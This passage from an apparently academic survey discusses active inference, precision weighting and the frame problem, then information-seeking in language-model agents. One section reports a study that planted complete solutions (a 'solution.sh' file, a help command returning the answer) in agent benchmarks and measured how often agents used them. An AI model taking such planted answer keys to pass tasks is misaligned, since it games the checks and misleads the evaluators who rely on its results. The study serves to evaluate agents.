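De Vries argues that robots with limited time, power and data might do better with smaller models if they learn only what their goals require. Because expected free energy weighs information against preferred outcomes, it favours learning that helps an agent reach its goals, which may lead to smaller models than undirected exploration would. De Vries gives the example of a robot deciding whether its model of a ball in flight should include wind. A football robot would try to settle the question if the answer affected its play.

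De Vries offers no experiment to support the claim and describes the engineering case for active inference as largely unvalidated. The formula also only partly supports the claim, because its information term does not distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Goals therefore make a model leaner mainly by steering the agent away from places where learning would set back those goals too much. AXIOM's behaviour in Cross shows the drawback. Guided only by its score, the agent had little reason to learn about most of the road, so it never found out how to cross it.

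A football robot that trains indoors would likewise be right to leave wind out of its model. When it first plays outdoors, the ball will stray from the path the robot predicted. If wind is on its list of candidate variables, the robot can test for it, perhaps by kicking the same ball in opposite directions. If not, it may attribute the errors to a bad camera and give its observations less weight.

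## Does precision weighting decide what is relevant? 2018–2026

Besides wind, the football robot could consider the colour of the stands, the referee's age and the day of the week, but it has no time to test everything. Choosing what to consider is the frame problem in its broad, philosophical form. Since 2018, several supporters of active inference have claimed that the theory solves this problem, largely through precision. On this view, an agent gives a high weight to what is relevant and a low weight to the rest. If they are right, an agent uses the same mechanism to decide which signals to trust and which parts of the world to think about.

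### Nothing to screen

Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*, argue that active inference dissolves the frame problem, so that nobody needs to solve it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The frame problem arises for systems that take in a piece of input, process it and produce an output. Such a system has to decide when to take input, which input to take and what to do with it.
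2. An active-inference agent is in constant contact with its surroundings. It predicts what its senses will register, and adjusts its model or its behaviour when a prediction fails.
3. It chooses plans by their expected free energy, which already favours plans that resolve uncertainty or lead to preferred outcomes.
4. Therefore the agent never has to screen information for relevance. Information becomes relevant by changing the agent's model or its choice of plan, and is irrelevant if it changes neither.

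Precision matters when sensory evidence is ambiguous. If a magician's assistant seems to vanish, the higher layers of the audience's model outweigh the visual evidence, and the audience treats the disappearance as an illusion. If someone isn't sure whether a friend has entered a theatre or joined the crowd outside, the higher layers don't settle on an answer until more evidence arrives from the lower layers.

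Linson and colleagues define relevance by its effect on the agent, which makes the problem look easier than it is. They accept that an agent may fail to take in something new and suffer for it, but by their definition, whatever it missed was irrelevant. The definition covers only what an agent treats as relevant, so it doesn't explain how an agent manages to treat the right things as relevant, which is the frame problem. Reynolds suspects that the argument only redescribes intelligent behaviour in the theory's own terms, and notes that mapping all of an organism's prior expectations would be an enormous task.

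### Trade-offs and stages

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, uses the term "relevance realization" for the process by which an agent picks out what matters in a world with far too much detail. In 2022 Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke connected this idea to predictive processing, the family of theories that treat the brain as a minimiser of prediction error. Vervaeke described the two approaches as converging on a solution to the frame problem in a talk, *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*. Their case comes down to this:

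1. An agent has to ignore nearly everything and still notice what matters.
2. Precision determines how much influence each signal has, so an agent ignores a signal by giving it low precision.
3. No fixed set of weights suits every situation, because an agent has to balance efficiency against resilience. More specifically, it must balance exploring against exploiting, specialising against generalising, and focusing against diversifying.
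4. Therefore relevance realization consists in continually readjusting precision between these extremes.

The household robot, for example, finds mugs fastest if it gives weight only to mug-shaped things, but it will then miss smoke from the toaster.

An agent also needs a sign of which way to adjust. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) explains that accounts of this kind emphasise how quickly errors are falling, and favour actions and strategies that reduce them fast. This is close to the learning progress that guided Oudeyer's robots, and it has the same weakness when progress comes late.

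Reynolds objects that the trade-offs are too general to select anything. An agent may need to explore more, but it usually has many ways to do so, and the trade-offs don't determine which one to try or which cue should prompt the switch. Precision could help a driver cope with poor light or an unknown road, but it is less clear how it would help when a kangaroo jumps into the traffic. Reynolds worries that precision becomes "a magic modulator", a name for whatever produces the right answer.

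Defenders can give precision a smaller part by building relevance in three stages:

1. Prior probabilities already reflect relevance to some extent. In a kitchen, a predictive agent expects mugs and kettles and is ready for them.
2. Priors are not enough, because unexpected things can matter too. Prediction errors register the unexpected, and precision determines which errors the agent takes seriously.
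3. Perception doesn't settle what to do, so the agent also compares plans by their likely consequences.
4. Therefore priors, weighted errors and planning together determine what is relevant.

This is more plausible than the claim that relevance and precision are the same thing. It is also easier to test on an example, because we can ask which stage determines what is relevant.

### What to weight in Dennett's story

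When Dennett's first robot pulled out the wagon carrying its battery, it already had the information that the bomb was on the wagon too, as Reynolds emphasises, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb.

Suppose the robot gives high precision to its camera's view of the bomb. This has no effect before the robot pulls the wagon, because the bomb is exactly where the robot expects it, and a prediction error of zero stays zero whatever its weight. The bomb's position on the wagon is irrelevant at this point by Linson and colleagues' definition, since it changes neither the robot's model nor its plan.

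A prediction error appears once the wagon moves. If the robot expected the bomb to stay put and sees that it has moved 5 cm, a weight of 0.8 on that error shifts its estimate of the bomb's position by 4 cm. Constant contact with the world is useful here, because a robot that kept predicting would get a warning within the first few centimetres, while Dennett's robot seems to plan once and then act. But knowing more accurately where the bomb is now isn't enough to predict that it will follow the wagon through the door. For that, the robot's model needs to link the wagon's position to that of its load.

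The third stage, planning, depends on the same link. Let $b$ be the probability the robot gives to the bomb coming along. Suppose its preferences are worth 6 nats for a rescued battery, −10 for an explosion next to the battery and 0 for leaving the battery where it is. The robot can pull at once, or it can give the wagon a small tug, see whether the bomb moves, and pull only if it doesn't. If the tug is free and safe, the two plans have pragmatic values of

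$$V_{\text{pull}} = 6(1-b) - 10b \qquad\qquad V_{\text{tug}} = 6(1-b)$$

Both plans reveal whether the bomb comes along, so their epistemic values are equal and the table leaves them out.

| Probability that the bomb comes along, $b$ | Pull at once (nats) | Tug first, then decide (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −10.00 | 0 |

A robot that gives the possibility even a 1% chance has a reason to tug first. If it gives the possibility no chance, it is as likely to pull at once as to tug first. The ranking of the plans therefore depends on $b$, a belief about cause and effect. Linson and colleagues suggest that the balance between exploring and pursuing preferences depends on how precise the preferences are, but doubling that precision would double every number in the table and leave the ranking unchanged.

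The robot could learn this belief from pushing a few loaded trolleys. It could learn that things on top of moving things usually move too, and apply this to a bomb it had never seen. Active inference allows such learning, so the theory can deal with Dennett's first robot, although the solution depends more on learning about trolleys than on precision.

The second robot, which gets stuck working out irrelevant consequences, is a harder case. Even 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations. A planner whose model has few links avoids most of these. If nothing connects the wagon to the walls, the planner never has to consider the walls' colour. The wheels do turn when the wagon moves, but a planner that works backwards from its preferences would leave this out, because neither the battery nor the explosion depends on the number of turns. Again, the links and the preferences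 determine what the robot leaves out before precision has any effect.

The links and the preferences still have to come from somewhere, such as a designer, evolution or the robot's own experience. Precision could play a larger part if a higher layer of the model recognised a situation in which loads matter and gave more weight to information about whatever was on the wagon. But that layer would have to recognise the situation by some of its features, which is how Dreyfus's regress of contexts begins.

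Dreyfus thought that people escape the regress through bodily skill, and cited chess masters who still play well when they have to move very fast while doing something else, such as counting. This is good evidence that experts don't reason their way to what is relevant, but their brains could still be weighting predictions, since that process need not be conscious. Linson and colleagues treat skill in much the same way, as a model refined by experience, but they disagree with Dreyfus about habits, which they describe as "context-free responses" that suppress anything new. Reynolds replies that a skilled person's habits are flexible and help that person notice what matters.

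### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

A loaded wagon calls for a familiar hypothesis. Reynolds gives another example, from the Sherlock Holmes story "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", where the detective sees a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from something puzzling to a hypothesis that would explain it. They distinguish selective abduction, which picks the best explanation from a list, from creative abduction, which comes up with an explanation that was not on the list. Reynolds's argument runs:

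1. Bayesian inference, including precision weighting, changes the probabilities of hypotheses an agent already has.
2. Flexible intelligence also needs creative abduction.
3. Nobody has shown that creative abduction is a form of Bayesian inference.
4. Therefore supporters of the theory have not shown that it explains all of cognition, or how an agent finds what is relevant.

Suppose a detective considers only poison, suffocation and shock, and initially finds them equally likely. The evidence in the room had a probability of 0.002 if the cause was suffocation, and 0.001 if it was poison or if it was shock. Bayes' rule then gives suffocation a probability of 50%, although the evidence would have been very surprising under all three hypotheses. If a snake would have produced the same evidence with a probability of 0.2, adding it with a prior of only 1% makes it the leading hypothesis, at about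 60%.

The detective could notice that all three explanations fit badly. But noticing this wouldn't give the detective the idea of a snake, and precision weighting may lead an agent to trust the evidence less, as it did with the robot that had no variable for the lamp.

Friston and others treat abduction as a kind of Bayesian model selection, in which an agent compares whole models by their evidence. This account fits selective abduction fairly well, though Reynolds cites the philosopher Igor Douven's view that even selective abduction may give different results from Bayes' rule. Among other philosophers, Bas van Fraassen dismisses abduction because it departs from Bayes' rule, whereas Peter Lipton considered abduction and Bayesian reasoning compatible but distinct.

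Another reply, from a commentary on *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, is that the priors are not arbitrary, because each layer of the brain's model uses sensory data to adjust the expectations of the layer below. This answers the complaint that Bayesian agents can start from any beliefs they like. It doesn't explain how the detective's list comes to include a snake, because adjusting a prior changes the probability of a hypothesis already on the list.

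However, Reynolds's second premise is weaker than it seems. Holmes already knew that snakes can kill, that they fit through narrow openings and that the room had such an opening. A model that can combine these facts implicitly contains the snake hypothesis, even if the agent has never considered it. Agents such as AXIOM also add components to their models mechanically, within limits their designers chose. Creative abduction may therefore be a search through combinations of familiar parts. But the number of combinations is vast, so the agent would need a way to decide where to search, which is the frame problem again.

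### When every belief may matter

Fodor thought a mind could think quickly if it consisted of modules that each consult only their own small store of information. A module that judges distance, for example, doesn't need to know what day it is. In predictive processing, by contrast, any belief in the hierarchy may influence any other. Reynolds suggests this openness may help an agent find what is relevant, but it also brings back Hamlet's problem, in which the agent may never stop thinking. An agent with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs that could be relevant to each other, even without counting larger groups.

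Precision offers a partial answer, because an agent need not follow up connections it gives little weight. Precision could also switch the brain to a simpler model, as Clark proposes in *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. But the brain would make that choice "given task and context", so something must already have identified the task and the context. Clark co-wrote the 2018 paper that claimed to dissolve the frame problem, but a year later made a more modest claim, quoted by Reynolds, that choosing an action in the light of a large body of knowledge is "no more challenging" for predictive processing than for traditional theories. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that predictive processing makes the problem worse, but it is far from a solution.

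A practical agent can always stop at a deadline, or when further thought no longer seems worth the time, though it will sometimes stop too early. People do too, so a theory of how people think can allow for occasional failures, but it has to explain why people so often stop at a good point.

### Having something at stake

Several critics think the explanation of relevance is missing an account of life. Reynolds discusses a 2022 paper in which Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, who are sympathetic to active inference, accept that most of its models are given their search space in advance. This means the modeller solves the frame problem before the agent starts. The three propose combining active inference with enactivism, which holds that things have meaning for an organism because it has to keep itself alive. That may be difficult, because *Laying down a forking path* (2022) finds deeper tensions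 between enactivism and the free-energy principle, which it argues can't be resolved just by clearing up misinterpretations.

Jaeger and colleagues go further and deny that any algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. Vervaeke is one of them, so a co-author of the 2022 proposal about precision now considers it incomplete. They argue as follows:

1. Before an agent can apply any rule or rule of thumb, it needs a well-defined problem, with a goal, a set of possible actions and a space to search.
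2. Organisms live in a "large world" where nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and where the relevant things have no common property by which to recognise them.
3. An algorithm always works within a frame that someone has given it. If it searches for a better frame, that search needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms nevertheless find what is relevant.
5. Therefore they don't do it by algorithm alone.

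They add that precision weights presuppose goals, because a signal can matter only to an agent for which something is good or bad. In their view, organisms have goals of their own because they continually build and repair themselves and die if they stop, whereas a machine has only the goals people give it.

The point about goals is a good one, because Dennett's robot needs to prefer an intact battery before the bomb can matter to it, and precision can't supply that preference. But the wider argument does not fully support its conclusion. The regress in the third premise stops if evolution or a designer provides the first frame, and a frame that works well enough can be improved from there. The fourth premise is true only in a weak sense, since organisms find what is relevant often enough to survive but overlook a great deal. The conclusion would follow only if organisms did something that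 no algorithm could approximate well enough for the same purpose. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can simulate parts of the process, and their claim that something is always left over rests partly on a conjecture by the biologist Robert Rosen.

It is also unclear how being alive would have helped the robot with the wagon. The robot already has a little at stake, because it will stop working without its battery. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that it still doesn't build or repair itself. But a bacterium does both, and it couldn't foresee that the bomb would move with the wagon. A goal gives an agent a reason to avoid an explosion, but the agent still has to know that pulling the wagon will lead to one.

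*What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a new active-inference account of relevance and earlier attempts, and concludes that neither they nor any other framework in cognitive science adequately explains relevance. This seems right for the general problem. Active inference can describe an agent that copes with the wagon, but only once the agent has suitable links and preferences, and nobody has shown how it would acquire these for every situation it might meet.

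### Ignoring and overlooking

Precision is most convincing as an explanation of how an agent ignores things its model already represents. Suppose the household robot has variables for 500 objects. While it collects mugs, it can give most of the others almost no weight, then shift weight to the toaster when it starts to smoke. If this works, a large model need not be slow or confusing to use, which removes one reason for keeping models small. An agent could keep adding variables and leave most of them idle most of the time.

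An agent can ignore something by giving it little weight, but it overlooks whatever its model has no variable or link for, and no choice of weights will change that. What it can take into account therefore depends on what designers or evolution built in, what it has learned since, and what its goals and body have led it to try. A robot that has never learned that loads move with wagons could still take the bomb along with the wagon, even if it gave the bomb more weight than anything else in the room.

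## Information-seeking in language-model agents, 2023–2026

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict how a text continues. A robot controlled by one would probably expect a bomb on a wagon to move with the wagon, even if the robot had never pushed a loaded trolley. Since 2023, developers have increasingly used these models as agents, which run commands, search the web or operate other programs and receive the results as text.

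A language-model agent starts with a much broader world model than a newly built curious robot, but its connection weights usually stay fixed while it acts. Only its context changes, meaning the text available to the model when it makes its next prediction. Suppose the household robot runs on a language model, and its context records that mugs vanish when the teenager's shoes are by the door. The model can then use the shoes to predict when another mug will vanish. Researchers call this in-context learning. Once the record no longer fits into the context, the robot loses what it learned, unless it has saved a note.

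This robot starts with teenagers, lamps and glare in its hypothesis class, so it will seldom lack a variable it needs in a home, but it may have no reason to look for evidence about those variables.

### Surprise at one's own answers

Some rewards that researchers call curiosity have little to do with an environment. Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct ones, but the models tend to settle too early on a few ways of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to reward rare kinds of answer by counting them, but most answers fell into the same few categories. They then rewarded the model for answers that it found surprising itself. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a question $q$, the bonus is the average surprisal per token under the model $\pi$:

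$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{total}} = r + \omega \min\left\{\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right\}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for correctness, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ caps it at a fraction of $r$. The weight $\omega$ falls during training. Suppose a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one −1 before the bonus, with $\omega = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a cap of 0.25. A correct answer then gets 1.05 in total if its average surprisal was 0.1 nats, and 1.20 if it was 0.4. Wrong answers with the same surprisals get −0.95 and −0.80, so confident mistakes get the lowest reward.

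Another bonus is larger when several estimates of an answer's eventual reward disagree. The method improved results on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points.

Amayuelas and colleagues don't count the surprisal bonus as curiosity, because it measures how unusual the model's own wording is rather than how well the model predicts anything outside itself. This is fair, but the disagreement bonus comes closer to curiosity, since it measures uncertainty about how the checker will judge an answer. The designers reduce both bonuses on a schedule during training, so the drive they provide eventually runs out.

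### Learning how a game works

Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, reward an agent for events in a text-based game that a language model predicts badly. Water turns a seed into a plant, a plant makes a small baby herbivore grow, and a large one needs two plants. The system repeats three steps:

1. A small neural network practises on the game for 3,600 events, and the system keeps the last 150.
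2. A language model reads those 150 events and proposes hypotheses about the game in plain English.
3. A copy of that model predicts the events with the hypotheses in its context. New hypotheses replace the old ones if they improve the predictions, and occasionally even if they don't.

The language model's weights never change. The table shows how much the hypotheses improved its predictions over the whole run, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction throughout.

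| How the player chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for surprisal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for learning progress on single events | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Rewarded for learning progress on groups of events | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Learning progress, which was meant to improve on surprisal, did worse than random play when the system measured it on single events. Those measurements were noisy, and the player mostly walked around, so the hypotheses explained only walking. Grouping similar events helped, but the designers had to supply the groups. Surprisal did well partly because the more complex events in this game happen to have longer descriptions, which are harder to predict. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to be true elsewhere.

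Before the system had any hypotheses, the model's three most likely predictions never included the right result when something grew. With the hypotheses from the surprisal-seeking player, they included it 74% of the time for plants, 2% for small herbivores and 29% for large ones. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's messages, all three figures fell to zero. The hypotheses often contained examples copied from the game, which no longer matched the new messages. So although the model could in principle state any rule expressible in English, its hypotheses improved these predictions only in the original version of the game.

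### Borrowed interests

A language model can also judge what is worth exploring and leave the exploring to a separate agent. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of images from earlier exploration and asked which image in each pair was more interesting. They trained a reward function on its choices and combined it with ensemble disagreement. In dull situations, the agent mainly seeks something interesting, such as a key. After finding it, the agent gives more weight to disagreement, so it tries actions whose results it can't predict.

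At a simulated desk, a robot arm with this reward handled most objects more often than an arm using Plan2Explore, which mostly just stretched out. In a dungeon game, the agent fetched keys and opened doors more often, and its world model later helped it learn the game's tasks faster. Both components were necessary. Without the disagreement reward, the agent carried a key to a locked chest and stayed next to it, because standing there with a key was rated interesting and opening the chest would have ended the game.

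This is a partial, practical answer to the frame problem. The agent doesn't have to learn from scratch that drawers matter more than empty air, because GPT-4 has already learned what people tend to care about. But GPT-4 compared the images before the exploration began, so the agent's interests cannot develop as it learns. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the comparisons with images from each new round.

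### Experiments that change the model's mind

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose its own hypotheses about a dataset. To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the program prompts it several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. The model then writes and runs a statistical test, and the program repeats the question. A search procedure builds a tree of hypotheses and favours branches that have changed the model's measured belief, while still trying others.

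Suppose the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. The program starts from even odds and counts all the answers so far, so its estimate of the model's belief rises from 25% to 55%. Because the estimate has crossed 50%, the search receives a reward of 1. If the model instead answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and 10 times out of 10 afterwards, the estimate rises from 75% to 86%. The program's formula gives this an information gain of 0.58 nats, but the reward is zero because the model was already leaning towards "true" and the search is rewarded only when the estimate crosses 50%.

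AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more such reversals than other search methods across 21 datasets, from biology to economics, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. Human experts also found about two thirds of them surprising, which suggests that they didn't know much of what the model didn't know. The findings stay in the search tree and don't alter the model. The system can relate the recorded variables in ways nobody asked for, but people chose the datasets, and it cannot measure anything new.

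### Solutions in plain sight

Most language-model agents have no curiosity reward while they work. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents would use valuable information they happened to find. They planted complete solutions in Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) and AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps, such as email and calendars). In the first two benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

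The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that Engländer and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further on particular tasks). Merely opening the file counted as using the solution.

| Benchmark | Runs in which agents saw the solution (%) | Runs in which agents used it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 |
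| AppWorld | over 90 | under 7 |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Cohere model used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they found it. Only gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution in most of the runs in which it found it.

Several things affected these rates:

- **Tools.** In one setup on SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 16.0% of runs when it had only a command line, and in 8.4% when it also had a file editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit, without looking around first.
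- **Reasoning budget.** When gpt-oss-120b could reason at greater length before acting, its use of solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37% of runs. In AppWorld it stayed near zero.
- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%.
- **Narrow fine-tuning.** A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for a model fine-tuned on a broader range of command-line tasks. The narrow model solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%) but slightly fewer within ten (about 66% against 69%).

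Engländer and colleagues conclude that the settings that make agents most curious also give the best results on the unmodified benchmarks. That was true of the instructions but not of the editor, which raised success on the unmodified SWE-Bench from 5.8% to 50.8% even though it halved the use of planted solutions in the setup above. An agent can evidently do well on ordinary tasks while paying less attention to the unexpected.

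### Inattentive or honest?

The agents may have noticed the solutions and left them alone because using them looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues checked a related possibility, that the agents suspected a trap, by having GLM-4.7 sort the reasoning that followed each ignored discovery into five categories. GLM-4.7 classified no case as suspicion. In SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of cases. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in half the cases, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution without any plan to look at it.

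However, none of the five categories covered an agent that thought the solution was off limits. Such an agent might have been classed under "prefers own approach", which never exceeded 5%, or among those that mentioned the solution and moved on. A model trained to avoid answer keys may also avoid them without writing down a reason. When the task told gpt-oss-120b to run the solution file, it did so in 95% of runs. The agent could therefore use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission, so the result fits both explanations.

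Other evidence supports inattention. Naming the file "README.md", a name programmers use for ordinary instructions, made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench. A message that asked the agent to reflect on what it had just seen, but gave no permission, raised use of the answer from 37% to 53%. Inattention is probably the main explanation on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. Scruples are harder to rule out in AppWorld, where a command openly offers the answer. A planted hint that is useful but isn't an answer, such as a note that a file has moved, would better distinguish the two explanations.

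None of the tested models was among the strongest available in April 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### The case against calling it curiosity

In November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues cited these results in a broader argument that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" and not curiously. While an agent works, its language model is a fixed function from the context to the probabilities of the next token. Developers can make the output more varied, search through several lines of reasoning or retrieve documents, but the function stays the same. Curiosity, as researchers in reinforcement learning have understood it, requires an agent that meets four conditions:

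- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions by where it expects its predictions to improve.
- The improvement outlasts the context in which it arose.

They add a fifth condition for open-ended curiosity, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. They judge that WorldLLM, SENSEI and AutoDiscovery show how a system can meet the first four. None fully meets the fifth, because people specified the game, asked for judgments of interest in advance or supplied the data. Voyager, an agent that saves skills as program code in a growing library, remembers what worked but doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions.

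As an agent's context fills up with observations, its predictions get better. Some researchers interpret this in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference about which of the patterns learned in pretraining applies. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can count as predicting the environment and improving from observation, but they point out that the agent still picks its actions to complete a task, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context.

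Their emphasis on the fixed function seems misplaced. Exact Bayesian agents, including the ideal knowledge-seeking agents, also turn their history into predictions by a rule that never changes. What matters is whether a language-model agent chooses informative actions and keeps what it learns. Saving notes helps it keep what it learns, but Amayuelas and colleagues doubt that notes will be enough in the long run, because the notes have to fit back into a limited context.

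The paper proposes a good test of whether an agent chooses actions for the information they provide. Researchers offer the agent several actions that are equally useful for its task and check whether it prefers the most informative one. If the agent has a built-in curiosity signal, removing that signal should eliminate the preference. For systems whose workings are hidden inside a network, the paper concludes only that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title but better supported by the evidence.

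### What a frozen model's errors can measure

A designer could also use a frozen model's in-context predictions to reward a separate program that chooses the actions. In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues worked out when such a reward can measure information gain. They assumed the frozen model predicts as an exact Bayesian would, and they allowed the reward to be any function of finitely many of the model's predictions, including predictions made with parts of the history hidden.

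Their main theorem is that for every such reward, there is an environment in which the reward's average differs from the expected information gain. The theorem covers environments that are partly random and in which the current state affects the next. In these environments, an observation can improve later predictions because the agent learns from it either how the world works or what state the world is in. If the robot sees a mug at the edge of a table, it can predict that the mug will be there a second later without having learned anything about how mugs behave.

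The best reward they found hides one observation $s_t$ and measures how much worse the frozen model $\rho$ then predicts everything that follows, up to the last step $T$:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\left[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\right]$$

Here $h_{t'}$ is the history before $s_{t'}$, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ hidden. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works and $a$ for the agent's actions, the average reward is

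$$\underbrace{I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{I(s_t;s_{t+1} \mid \theta, h_t, a_t)}_{\text{carry-over of the state}} - \underbrace{I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t, a_{t:T-1}, s_{t+1:T})}_{\text{what } s_t \text{ would add to later data}}$$

The last term goes to zero as more observations follow, if they eventually reveal $\theta$. The carry-over remains.

The positive theorem concerns series of separate experiments, where one result affects the next only through what both reveal about $\theta$. The carry-over is then zero, and the average reward approaches the true information gain. For example, the first toss of the robot's coin has an expected gain of 0.278 bits. The reward for that toss averages 0.096 bits if one more toss follows and 0.145 if two follow, and it approaches 0.278 as the series gets longer.

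Elmoznino and colleagues tested the idea with small networks trained for three tasks: estimating an unknown function, breaking codes in the game Mastermind and discovering the rules of a potion-mixing game. In the two games without noise, a reward for surprisal did about as well as the new reward. When the tasks contained noise, agents rewarded for surprisal did worse than random ones, while the new reward still worked well.

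Working language-model agents differ greatly from the setting of the positive theorem. Large models are often poorly calibrated, so their predictions may be far from Bayesian, and a model trained on randomly collected data may predict badly on data that a curious agent selects. The theorem also excludes most of what these agents do, because their actions change what they observe later. A coding assistant that edits a file changes the results of its later commands, much as the robot changes what it will see next by walking through a door.

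### Skill at inquiry

The newest results show that language models can be very good at finding things out when a task requires it. *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap suggests that the program around a model still affects its performance considerably, but both scores would be hard to explain if the agents merely sampled at random.

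*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data, the model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model uses the report to design the next one. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

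Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, equivalent to matching in about 17 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

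Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing a problem as part of research taste, but TasteVal fixes the problem, the data and the measure of success. Choosing a problem is harder to score. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had picked the better proposal in each pair, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those picks only 77% of the time.

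### Skill without a drive

An agent can have this skill without a standing drive to seek information. The mouse that plans ahead checks the cue because doing so gets it more food, and it would ignore a cue unrelated to food. Opus 5.5 may likewise run an experiment only because it expects a better score. TasteVal can't show whether this is so, since every attempt ends when the time or computing budget runs out, and nobody sees what the model would do after finishing early. The planted solutions don't isolate the drive either. They were useful for the task, so an agent that overlooked them was doing its job badly as well as showing little curiosity.

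A more direct test would let an agent finish its task, then give it spare time and something puzzling unrelated to its work. WorldLLM's player would presumably keep looking for surprises, because its designers reward only that, but it is a small network in a small game. There is much less reason to expect this of an agent trained to finish tasks.

Skill alone could widen an agent's world model a great deal, as long as people keep setting it new problems and it keeps what it learns. What it investigates would then depend on what people ask. A household robot running on Opus 5.5 could probably find out where the missing mugs had gone if someone asked it to. Otherwise it might pass clues every evening and report only that another mug was missing.

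## Attempts to keep information-seeking within bounds, 2020–2026

A household robot with a strong curiosity reward would have the opposite fault. It would probably investigate the missing mugs, but might also drop the others to see how they break. Some limits on such behaviour come from outside the curiosity drive. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor, and an active-inference agent stays put when its preferences outweigh what it could learn. Designers have also tried adjusting the drive itself, restricting what the world model contains, and separating learning about the world from acting in it.

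### A bonus that adjusts itself

Designers usually multiply a curiosity bonus by a fixed number, $\lambda$, and add it to the task reward. An agent may never find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge if $\lambda$ is too small, but it neglects easy points in other games if $\lambda$ is too large. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that, across 61 Atari games, an agent with a random network distillation (RND) bonus had a 49% chance of beating one trained on the score alone.

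Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets an agent be curious only if its score doesn't suffer. If $J_E$ is the expected score of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and $J_{E+I}$ its expected score plus bonus, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

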